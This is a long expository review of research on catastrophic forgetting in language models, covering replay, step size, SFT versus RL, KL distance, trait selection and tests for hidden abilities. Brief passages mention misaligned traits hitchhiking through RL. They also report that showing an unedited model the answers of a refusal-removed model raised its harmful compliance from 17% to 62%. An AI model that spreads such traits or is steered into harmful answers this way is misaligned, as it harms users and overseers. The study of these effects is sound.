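A wider model loses less of what it learned about a rare task because it can learn the common tasks more completely. Huang and colleagues proved that the combined update from the common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of how much the model has left to learn about them. If that amount falls to a hundredth, the limit on the update falls to a tenth. What the model learned about the rare task is then much more likely to last until the next example of that task.

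They tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so that the total number stayed the same. Narrow models learned something from each batch but lost most of it before the next, while wide models retained enough to build on. This could also partly explain why Gu and colleagues' small model retained so little of a biography after 3,000 readings, though they did not test for it.

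Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in language models. They trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added examples of two invented tasks that were unlikely to occur in that text. Both tasks gave each of 100 random tokens a hidden value from 0 to 99. In one, the model was given two of these tokens and had to predict whether the first had the lower value. In the other, it had to predict the token for the sum of the two values modulo 100. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 examples of each task for testing, so memorising the training examples was not enough to do well.

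Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. When the comparison task appeared at least ten times in each batch of about 4 million tokens, models of all sizes had similar loss on it once they were equally good at predicting ordinary text. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued. A model that received its examples in bursts 100 batches apart did worse than one that received the same number spread evenly.

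The updates are consistent with this explanation. Huang and colleagues selected the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task and measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that improved performance on that task. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction, the overlap averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million weights, though it varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with a billion weights, the average was below 0.0001.

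A small model that keeps losing an ability in this way isn't necessarily incapable of it, though the usual test would count the ability as never learned because no saved copy of the model performs it well. In the simple linear experiments, every model could learn any one of the tasks in isolation. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger. Their language experiments covered only two small tasks, and they did not test models above 4 billion weights or models trained for unusually long.

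### Full models and replay

Marek and colleagues pretrained two models of 6 million weights each on English, one with 20 tokens per weight (about 120 million tokens) and the other with 17,000 (about 100 billion). At 2 to 4 bits per weight, the first model had 0.1 to 0.2 bits of storage for each training token, and the second had around a thousandth of that. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Spanish and measured how well they still predicted English.

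They protected the English with replay, which means mixing earlier data, or samples that imitate it, into the new training. The loss became

total loss = loss on Spanish + *c* × KL divergence on replayed text

The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from their values before fine-tuning, and *c* sets the weight given to this change. A frozen copy of the model wrote the replayed text, so it did not have to come from the original training data.

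The model with spare capacity improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. In the saturated model, a large *c* preserved English but held back Spanish, while a small *c* let Spanish improve but made English worse. Models of the same size trained on a mixture of both languages until they stopped improving could not do well at both either, so the order of training was not the only cause. This is the clearest case of a small model having to give something up. Marek and colleagues did not try to recover the lost English, so the experiment does not show whether it was suppressed or erased.

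Replay prevented most of the forgetting in models with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematics, and the KL penalty kept its predictions on general text close to the original ones, whether the replayed text was real or written by the model. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on tests of science and general knowledge, and the KL penalty almost eliminated the drop. But when they instead trained the model to predict the next token of substitute text from another model's training data, it forgot more than it did without replay. They suggest that the model was then learning another new body of text, whereas the KL penalty only discourages changes in its predictions.

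If replay can preserve an ability while the model learns the new task just as well, the two were not competing for the model's capacity. In that case, a developer can keep a coding assistant's knowledge of Roman history without making it worse at coding.

Most of these runs used very small models, with up to 46 million weights, and only the Verilog experiment was at the scale of a billion. Marek and colleagues also inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss, and did not measure how much information the models had stored. Other researchers have reported that long pretraining makes models harder to fine-tune, possibly for reasons other than a lack of capacity. Saturation may well matter in practice, though. About 7 to 20 training tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, but some small models designed to run on little compute have been trained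 on as many as 60,000 per weight.

### When early training gets in the way

The utility theorem assumes that a full model will reallocate its capacity whenever it can learn something more useful. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) found that small networks do this poorly. They first trained simple image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then mainly on a proper classification task. Small networks that started with the random labels did worse at the task than networks of the same size that started with the task, even though they were large enough to learn it well. Large networks did about equally well in either order.

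By the end, networks of all sizes did badly on the random labels they had learned first. The small networks had largely forgotten these labels, but having learned them still held the networks back. Harwani and Zheng also compared the neurons most active after each phase and found that small networks reused more of them, while large ones had other neurons available. It seems that losing an ability does not necessarily free the capacity it used.

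Their language experiments, with models of 100 million to a billion weights, are harder to interpret. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English, ended up worse at English than models trained on English throughout, but they had also seen much less of it. Harwani and Zheng observed that the models had mostly stopped improving by the end of each half, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Replacing 30% of the updates with English from the start shrank the gap in the billion-weight models. This is like replay in reverse, because the model sees some of its later material early.

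### Do larger models forget less?

If forgetting came only from limited capacity, larger models should forget less. The best-known evidence that they do is Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer's *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022). They found that large pretrained networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance grew with the size of both the model and its pretraining dataset. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), they suggested that larger models represent different things in more independent directions. This would reduce interference, much as in Huang and colleagues' larger models. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) also reports that greater width strongly reduces forgetting.

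Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models, on five writing tasks in turn, from simplifying text to composing headlines. Averaged over the five stages, the model with 1.1 billion weights lost 9.5% of its original score on a test of general knowledge, and the one with 7.1 billion lost 18.4%. The larger model also lost more in reasoning and reading comprehension.

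Much of this difference may come from how they measured forgetting. The knowledge test offers four answers to each question, so guessing gives about 25%. The smaller model started at 27.2%, so it could lose only about two points before reaching that level. The larger one fell from 33.1% to 25.6%, which is also close to guessing. The reading test also has four options, and the smaller model fell from 36.8% to 27.3% on it, while the larger fell from 48.8% to 33.1%. Counting only the part of each score above 25%, the smaller model lost 81% of its reading ability and the larger lost 66%, so by this measure the smaller model forgot more. Luo, Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they started higher. But in mT0, another family they tested, the larger model finished below the smaller one in both knowledge and reasoning.

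Later work suggests that the answer depends on what is held equal when models of different sizes are compared. Marek and colleagues took models with the same pretraining loss and trained them to the same loss on mathematics. The larger models forgot less, but replay made much more difference than size. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that larger models started with better general abilities but faced the same trade-off during supervised fine-tuning. Models of every size lost a substantial part of their performance on earlier tests when they reached high accuracy on a set of science questions. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes earlier studies in which size helped only pretrained networks, or stopped helping after longer training.

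The amount of new training can easily distort these comparisons. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained Pythia models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much their loss rose on earlier kinds of text. The rise was 3.1 for the model with 160 million weights and 0.10 for the one with 12 billion. But every model got the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had far less new text per weight. In longer runs, the 12-billion-weight model's loss rose by 0.044 after 40 million tokens and by 0.076 after 160 million. It still forgot less than the small models, but some of its apparent resistance to forgetting came from the short training.

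Han and colleagues also found that much of the forgetting had little to do with capacity. When a token hardly ever appears in the new text, training keeps lowering its score. The gradients are tiny, but Adam's rescaling turns them into nearly full-sized steps. Raising the small constant in Adam's divisor from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, for the output layer alone, almost stopped these changes. In seven settings, with models from 410 million to 12 billion weights, this prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting. The models generally learned Korean just as well, although results for the smallest varied widely between runs. That part of the forgetting therefore cannot have been needed to make room for Korean.

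## Does training harder on one task remove more of the rest?

Han and colleagues prevented much of the forgetting in their Korean experiments by changing one constant in the optimiser. How much a model forgets therefore depends on both the new task and how the developer trains the model. "Training harder" could mean taking larger steps, taking more steps, using narrower data, or training until the model behaves very differently from the original. These often happen together, but they cause different amounts of forgetting.

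### Larger steps and more steps

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion weights, to call software tools. They trained separate copies under two settings, each with two passes through the same 4,046 examples. One setting used a step size of 0.00005 and 64 examples per update, and the other used a step size of 0.00001 and 16 examples per update. Tool-use scores rose from 41.24% to 67.35% with the larger steps and to 66.32% with the smaller ones. The average score on six tests of earlier abilities fell from 64.97% to 54.26% with the larger steps, but only to 63.54% with the smaller ones.

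The gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use and kept 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question.

The gentler run used smaller batches, so it made more updates, about 506 compared with 126. Adam moves a weight by roughly the step size at most in each update, so multiplying the step size by the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far any weight could move. Ignoring the gradual reduction in step size that both runs shared, the limit is 0.0051 for the gentler run and 0.0063 for the other. Although these limits are close, the gentler run lost 1.4 points on its earlier abilities and the other lost 10.7.

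The same calculation gives a more striking result for Llama-3.1-8B, which Joshi and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gentler run made eight times as many updates, each a fifth of the size, so its weights could have moved further (0.015 compared with 0.009). Yet its average score on other abilities rose by 0.55 points, while the average for the run with larger updates fell by 33 points. The gentler run also gained more on MMLU, 12.13 points compared with 9.34.

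It is not clear why some training runs caused so much forgetting. Weight decay cannot be the cause in the main experiments, which did not use it. Slow drift from gradient noise is also unlikely, because the catastrophic forgetting began early in training. Neither the loss on the new task nor the total distance that the weights moved, by the three measures tried, distinguished the damaging runs from the harmless ones. A shortage of capacity does not fully explain the damage either, because a model with 14 billion weights showed the same pattern and a gentler setting could often teach the same model nearly as much with little forgetting.

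The number of training steps matters when the other settings stay the same. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), Damjan Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Forgetting increased with both the number of updates and the number of trained weights, following a shifted power law (a constant plus a power). It also rose linearly as the loss on the new data fell. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights could prevent forgetting.

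Bethune, Grangier and colleagues fitted a similar law in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025). They measured how much a model's loss on its pretraining data rises after fine-tuning on a new kind of text. Apart from a constant, and with no replay, the rise is

A × D^β / N^α

where D is the amount of new data, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. Doubling the data multiplies this term by 2^β, and doubling the size of the model divides it by 2^α. Replay can almost eliminate the effect, since mixing in as little as 1% of pretraining data stopped the models from forgetting it.

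Neither law includes the step size, so neither gives the minimum forgetting for a given amount of learning. They describe what happens as a developer continues with much the same training recipe. The Qwen and Llama runs show that changing the recipe can affect forgetting far more than continuing with the same one.

Reducing the step size can also limit how well a model learns the new task. On a set of chemistry questions, a third pass through the data at a low step size improved the results slightly but did not match two passes at a higher one. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) report that when models were trained on their own correct answers, reducing the step size from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the models then failed to reach the same score on the new task, even after ten passes.

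### The cost of the last few points

Developers often choose a step size by trying several and keeping the model with the best score on the new task. This can cause more forgetting than necessary, because near the best step size the new-task score barely changes, while forgetting may still be rising steeply. Suppose that reducing the step size slightly from its best value lowers the new-task score by 0.1 points and reduces forgetting by 1 point. Reducing it by twice as much would lower the score by about 0.4 points and reduce forgetting by about 2, since the loss in score near a peak grows with the square of the distance from it, while the reduction in forgetting grows in proportion to the distance.

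Joshi and colleagues proposed two other rules for choosing a setting. Let Δ_L be the gain in accuracy on the new task and Δ_R the change in average accuracy on nine kinds of earlier ability, which is negative if the model forgets. The first rule picks the setting with the largest

Δ_L + Δ_R

so it accepts another point of gain only if that costs less than a point of forgetting. The second allows a fixed amount of forgetting, ε, and picks the largest Δ_L for which −Δ_R is no more than ε.

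They compared 21 combinations of step size and batch size on each of three tasks. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-7B gained and lost under the first rule and under the usual one.

| New task | Best total: gain | Best total: loss | Best task score: gain | Best task score: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.8 |
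| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 9.9 |

On chemistry, the last 2.2 points of gain came with a loss of 7.1 points elsewhere. On the other two tasks, both rules led to the same setting, so the last points of gain do not always cause the most forgetting. The bar exam also shows a trade-off that tuning could not remove, since the gain fell from 23.3 points to 7.3 when the second rule limited forgetting to 3 points.

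The setting chosen for chemistry lowered the model's average score by only 1.4 points, but its score for following instructions fell from 73.3% to 64.2%. A rise in its coding score from 60.1% to 65.9% offset much of that drop. A developer using the first rule would accept this trade even if they cared far more about instructions than about code. The rule also leaves out any ability that nobody tests, such as recalling Roman emperors.

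Most of the nine measured abilities rose and fell together across the different settings. When Joshi and colleagues chose settings using only three of them (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests), they made the same choices as with all nine. Protecting a few varied abilities may therefore protect others too, although this is less certain for abilities very different from those tested.

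The losses also varied by type of test. At the largest step size, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a free-form answer, such as writing a program, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. This difference would make sense if the models had kept much of their knowledge but become worse at producing an answer in the required form.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

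Many of the worst reported cases of forgetting come from supervised fine-tuning, and several groups have found that RL causes much less of it. In *RL's Razor*, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal trained a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For RL they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

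Because step size and other settings affect both learning and forgetting, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the new-task score rose, scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly level with RL but fell substantially with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in the unrelated scores.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The example answers for SFT came from a much larger Llama model. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, SFT raised its Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered its score on other tests by 36.4. RL raised its Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other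 tests.

They then looked for the cause by removing parts of the RL method. When they removed the KL penalty, models forgot as little as before, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little in most cases. The most likely explanation was therefore on-policy data, the model's own current outputs.

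Two forms of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supported the idea that training on on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model in its current state, reduces forgetting. A model trained on correct answers that it had written before training began still forgot a lot. When it instead wrote a fresh set before each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched the task score of ordinary SFT. These fresh sets are only approximately on-policy, but producing them takes much less computation than writing new answers at every training step.

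*RL's Razor* reports a similar experiment on chemistry questions that also tested whether RL's advantage comes from making wrong answers less likely. Two on-policy methods preserved earlier abilities better than two offline ones, whether or not they used wrong answers in training.

Joshi and colleagues dispute that off-policy data is the reason SFT causes so much forgetting. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments and added SFT runs with smaller steps and batches. Each cell below gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tests.

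| Model and new task | SFT, larger steps | SFT, smaller steps | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

All the SFT runs used off-policy data, so the source of the data cannot explain the difference between the two SFT columns. Gentler SFT preserved the larger model's other abilities about as well as RL did, but taught it less about following instructions. The smaller model still forgot less with RL than with gentler SFT.

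The first column may not closely repeat the original experiments. Chen and colleagues give a step size of 0.000005 for their larger models, but Joshi and colleagues used 0.00005 for this column, following the training script that Chen's group released. The repeated runs reproduced the general pattern of heavy forgetting, but a tenfold difference matters a great deal in a dispute about step size. The results in the RL column also come from a single setting for each experiment, so more tuning might have improved them.

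A broader comparison tested SFT against self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from example answers. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer, while a slowly updated copy is given the example answer and supplies better probabilities for each token. With settings tuned for both gain and retention, the two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT gained 18.5 points within the 3-point limit on forgetting, compared with 7.3 for SFT. With the settings that gave the best total, training on bar exam questions lowered the model's mathematics score by about 19 points under SFT and 2 under SDFT.

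SDFT also allowed a wider range of step sizes before forgetting became catastrophic, but training took about 1.9 times as much computation. On-policy training seems mainly to make a poor choice of settings less damaging, and on some tasks it also seems to offer a better trade-off than SFT reached at any setting tried.

### Distance from the original model

*RL's Razor* offers an explanation that could cover both step size and the source of the data. On this account, forgetting depends on how far the model's behaviour on the new task has moved from its original behaviour. The KL divergence measures this. For one prompt it is

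KL(old, new) = Σ old(y) × log(old(y) / new(y))

where old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. The researchers average it over prompts from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without any data on the abilities at risk.

In a small-scale test, researchers pretrained a network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. Reinforcement learning (RL) let the network use any of the correct answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made it copy one arbitrary way of choosing among them.

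SFT caused more forgetting at the same accuracy, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results of both methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change and a little over half for changes in internal activations. In the language models, the KL fit explained 71%.

SFT on correct labels calculated to move the network as little as possible caused less forgetting than RL, even though those labels were fixed in advance and therefore off-policy. This is good evidence that, in this small network, how far training moved the network mattered more than whether the data was on-policy.

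RL tends to stay close to the original model because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose the network sees a 4, any even digit counts as correct, and the network gives a probability of 50% to "4", 25% to "6", 5% to "0" and 20% to odd digits. If training removes the wrong answers and scales up the rest in proportion, the probabilities of the even digits become 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. The divergence from new to old is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. If SFT trains the network to answer "0" to every even digit, the divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, although accuracy is perfect in both cases.

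*RL's Razor* proves that removing wrong answers in this way gives the smallest possible divergence for a model that is always right. It extends the result to the end point of RL under certain conditions, including that the set of possible models has a convenient mathematical shape. The proof uses the divergence from the new model to the old, rather than the old-to-new divergence used in the law about forgetting. The two can differ greatly, but in the digit experiment the new-to-old version predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

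Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, tasks and methods. A linear fit would therefore account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, although this figure is not directly comparable with one from a quadratic fit. Some individual results are hard to reconcile with the law. When the smallest Qwen model learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, the divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points on other tests. When it learned from the larger Llama model's answers, the divergence was 9.2 but it lost only 11.9 points.

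Combining different tasks may also weaken the correlation. RL on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the smallest Llama model without any loss. No training method produced a divergence that large in the same model on general knowledge or instruction following. A divergence of 70 may mean something different for a number puzzle than for a multiple-choice question. Each estimate also came from only 100 examples.

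*Retaining by Doing* simulates a model's possible answers as a curve with humps, one for what the model already knows and another for the new task. If the model starts with only one hump, training has to move it from its old position, and RL loses slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT (0.70 compared with 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1). If it starts with two, RL can move the second towards the new task and leave the first nearly intact, while SFT loses 0.12. When the researchers placed the new task further away, RL also caused forgetting. The simulation uses simple curves, but it suggests that on-policy training protects a model best when some of its existing answers are already near the right ones.

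The simplest experiment that could decide between these accounts would be to measure how far the SFT runs with larger and smaller steps diverged from the original model, using KL divergence. If the runs with smaller steps diverged less, a small step size may work by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. If they diverged just as much and the models still kept their abilities, the KL account would be wrong for those runs.

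Testing the role of on-policy data would require training models with SFT and RL to the same task score and the same divergence, after tuning both methods for retention. If the RL models still forgot less, the source of the data would matter beyond its effect on divergence. Experiments with recorded RL answers already provide partial evidence. In the digit experiment, SFT on answers from a finished RL model matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that language models trained on answers saved from an RL run forgot only slightly more than models trained with RL itself.

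The evidence so far suggests that the distance a model's behaviour moves on the new task is a useful but incomplete predictor of how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* acknowledges that this distance doesn't explain how the forgetting happens. It would also miss any damage that leaves behaviour on the new task unchanged. This may have happened in Luo and colleagues' experiments, where the model kept slowly losing unused grammar rules long after its output had settled.

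### Long pretraining

The same training can also harm one model more than another. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, from different points in pretraining. After the same kind of fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

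Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity. As pretraining continues, a change of a given size to the weights does more damage, even when the change is random noise. The result resembles Marek and colleagues' finding about a saturated small model, but the explanation is different. Unlike a saturated model, a sensitive one might keep its abilities if the developer changed its weights more carefully. A developer who reuses a training recipe from an earlier version of a model may therefore cause more forgetting without training any harder in the usual sense.

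### Does training on mathematics help or harm other abilities?

Training a model on mathematics might improve its science or planning by giving it practice in careful reasoning, but it could also make the model so specialised in maths problems that it gets worse at other things. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, science questions, planning, coding and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas.

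Those models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B. They trained it only on mathematics, using either SFT or RL. The RL models generally improved in other areas too, while the SFT models often lost general abilities. SFT also changed the models' internal representations and word choice much more than RL did.

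Narrow data alone does not determine what a model loses. Training on the same subject matter improved other abilities under one method and reduced them under another. On a smaller scale, effects also differed within a single run in the chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues, where SFT improved the model's coding but harmed its ability to follow instructions. Their results also raise the question of how much Qwen3-14B would have forgotten if its SFT had used settings chosen for retention. Until someone tests that, it is too early to conclude that SFT on mathematics must harm everything else.

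It is hard to define which capabilities are unrelated. A developer might reasonably expect mathematics to be related to coding because both involve reasoning, but whether training on one improves the other depends on the training method.

### How RL selects among behaviours

RL reinforces whole answers, including features that the reward does not measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method developed by Teun van der Weij and colleagues for calculating what happens to such features. It measures the training pressures that make a trait, meaning a feature of a model's behaviour, more or less common. The researchers aim to find out why misaligned traits spread and how to stop them.

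*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches a similar question using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Give each answer a trait score *s*, for example 1 if it contains a remark about history and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If T is the average trait score, then one update changes it by

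T(after) − T(before) = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if training tends to favour answers with the trait, negative if it tends to disfavour them, and zero if the trait has no linear relationship with how much training favours an answer. The full Price equation also has a term for changes in the trait scores, which is zero here because each answer's score stays fixed.

Suppose half of a model's answers to coding problems are correct and RL removes all the wrong ones. The correct answers double in probability, so they have ω = 2, and the wrong ones have ω = 0. If 20% of each kind contain a historical remark, the covariance between ω and the remarks is zero and the rate of remarks stays at 20%. If remarks appear in 10% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, perhaps because they distract from the code, the rate falls from 20% to 10%. If they appear in 30% of correct answers and 10%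 of wrong ones, the rate rises from 20% to 30%. The reward is the same in all three cases and does not depend on the remarks.

The simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* works similarly. It has a fixed set of prompts and possible answers, so every quantity can be calculated exactly. Changing only which answers had the trait, with the rewards held constant, altered how the trait developed but not the course of the reward.

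Under this kind of selection, a trait declines on average if it tends to accompany answers that training makes less likely, and it can spread if it accompanies successful ones. This doesn't imply that RL removes whatever the reward ignores. In a real run, a trait unrelated to success can still drift, because each update uses only a small sample of answers. If the reward penalised long answers, however, even a harmless historical remark would lower an answer's score, and selection would work against such remarks.

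The equation also describes only the model's behaviour on the training prompts. A fall in historical remarks could therefore be suppression rather than a loss of knowledge. If none of the coding prompts draws on the model's knowledge of Roman history, the covariance can't measure what happens to that knowledge.

Redwood Research's behavioural selection model predicts that training will favour a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. The model also allows for implicit priors, which make some patterns likelier from the start. Selection neither favours nor acts against knowledge that doesn't affect behaviour during training.

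## When an ability vanishes from a model's answers, is it gone?

A model trained to estimate the nutritional content of meals can fail to identify requests that have nothing to do with food. In one example from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a nutrition model assigned a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!" The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion weights, on 40,000 English meal descriptions, then inserted unrelated requests into the same prompt. The original model identified 99.6% of them as irrelevant, while the fine-tuned model identified 10.7%.

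The fine-tuned model could still estimate the fat in a described meal, so it could probably still tell a meal from a greeting. The prompt told the model to point out irrelevant requests, and the researchers counted an answer as a failure if it contained a phrase such as "contributes about", which the models use when they list nutrients. Even with that instruction, the test measured what the model wrote in response to irrelevant requests rather than whether it could recognise them.

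To recover the lost abilities, the researchers had the fine-tuned model answer first, then gave the request and that answer to the original model, with instructions to keep the answer unless it contained a clear error. Three nutrition models recognised an average of 98.8% of unrelated requests before fine-tuning, 22.6% after it and 98.0% with this method. Across 19 pairs of models for nutrition, mathematics and coding, the method closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. One coding model had lost 73.4 points on a test of conversation, and the method came within 0.8 points of the original score.

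However, the final answers came from the original model, which had never lost the ability. When the fine-tuned nutrition models reread their own answers under the same instructions, they recognised only 17.9% of the unrelated requests. The recovery is useful to a developer who has kept the original model, but it does not show that the ability survived in the fine-tuned weights.

In a smaller experiment, Tang, Hua and colleagues averaged the two models' probabilities for each next token. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on 100 unrelated requests only from 8% to 11%. The fine-tuned model gave the word "contributes" such a high probability that it was usually still chosen after averaging. Much of the loss may therefore come from a very strong tendency towards one wording.

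### Four tests for a missing ability

The easiest test is to change the prompt. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite earlier work in which a different prompt restored a lost ability. If the ability returns, it was still in the weights, unless the model learned what to do from the new prompt. Testers can check for that by giving the same prompt to a model that never had the ability.

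A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model has lost an ability, because a completely intact ability can still fail to appear under a particular prompt. Tang, Hua and colleagues took models that had stopped refusing harmful requests after an edit to their weights, and showed these models' answers to the unedited originals. The originals gave harmful answers to 17% of the requests on their own and to 62% after seeing the edited models' answers, although their own weights had not changed.

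A linear probe looks at the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The tester records the activations *a*, a long list of numbers, while the model reads a question and a proposed answer. The probe then calculates

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

and labels the answer correct if the score is above zero. The tester finds the values of *w* and *b* from labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the activations still separate right answers from wrong ones, but not that the model can use this information when it writes. With few examples and thousands of activations, the probe may also learn part of the task by itself. A failed probe leaves open the possibility that the information is there in a more complicated form.

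Light retraining on unrelated data is stronger evidence, because it changes what the model can do. If retraining on a few ordinary conversations restores a model's ability to solve difficult mathematics problems, those conversations can't have taught it the mathematics. If the ability doesn't return, the tester may have chosen the wrong data.

The most informative test is the relearning ratio, *N*(back)/*N*(new), which, unlike the other tests, can provide positive evidence of erasure. Hermann Ebbinghaus used a similar idea in 1885, measuring memory by the effort saved when relearning a list. However, measuring *N*(new) would mean pretraining a large language model without Roman history, which is rarely practical. Slow relearning can also reflect deep suppression, as Luo and colleagues found with their artificial grammar.

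### Thin wrappers around old abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) made an influential early argument that fine-tuning leaves abilities intact. To know exactly what abilities their models had, they used Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into network weights. One program counted how often a particular letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the resulting network to count a different letter.

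Suppose the network can already count *a*s and is fine-tuned to count *b*s on strings that always have two more *b*s than *a*s. It can get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding two. This method fails on strings without that pattern, but the network only has to learn a small adjustment to use it. Jain and colleagues call such an adjustment a "wrapper".

Researchers found that wrappers, small changes learned in fine-tuning that hide an existing ability, were often confined to a few weights or neurons. When they deleted these, the network performed its original task again and lost the new one. Linear probes could also still recover the original outputs. The researchers found similar results in models that had learned their abilities from artificial grammars, and tests on models trained on simple children's stories supported them. When they retrained a model on some of its earlier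 data, it recovered an apparently missing ability within a few steps.

This is good evidence that a behaviour can disappear while the underlying ability stays almost intact. But the clearest wrappers appeared when the new task could reuse the old ability. Counting *a* helped the network to count *b*, so it could learn the new task without replacing the old ability. Knowledge of Roman history may not help a model learn to code in the same way. The experiments also used step sizes often 10 to 1,000 times smaller than in pretraining, and larger ones might do more lasting damage.

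### Correct answers behind random outputs

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to remove skills from Llama 2 7B by training it on random answers. They used 21 tasks, each reduced to a choice between two options. They first trained the model on the correct answers, then on the same questions with answers chosen at random. For each task they calculated

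forget ratio = (accuracy before random training − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 50%)

A fall from 90% to 50% gives a ratio of 1, meaning the model now does no better than guessing. A fall from 90% to 80% gives 0.25.

The task used for testing predicted the amount of forgetting better than the task used for training. After training on random answers, the model answered new questions about whether one sentence follows from another almost at random. On questions about science and everyday physical situations, it learned the random answers to the training questions but still answered similar new ones correctly. Training on random answers to science questions could even ruin the model's judgements about sentences while leaving intact its ability to answer new science questions.

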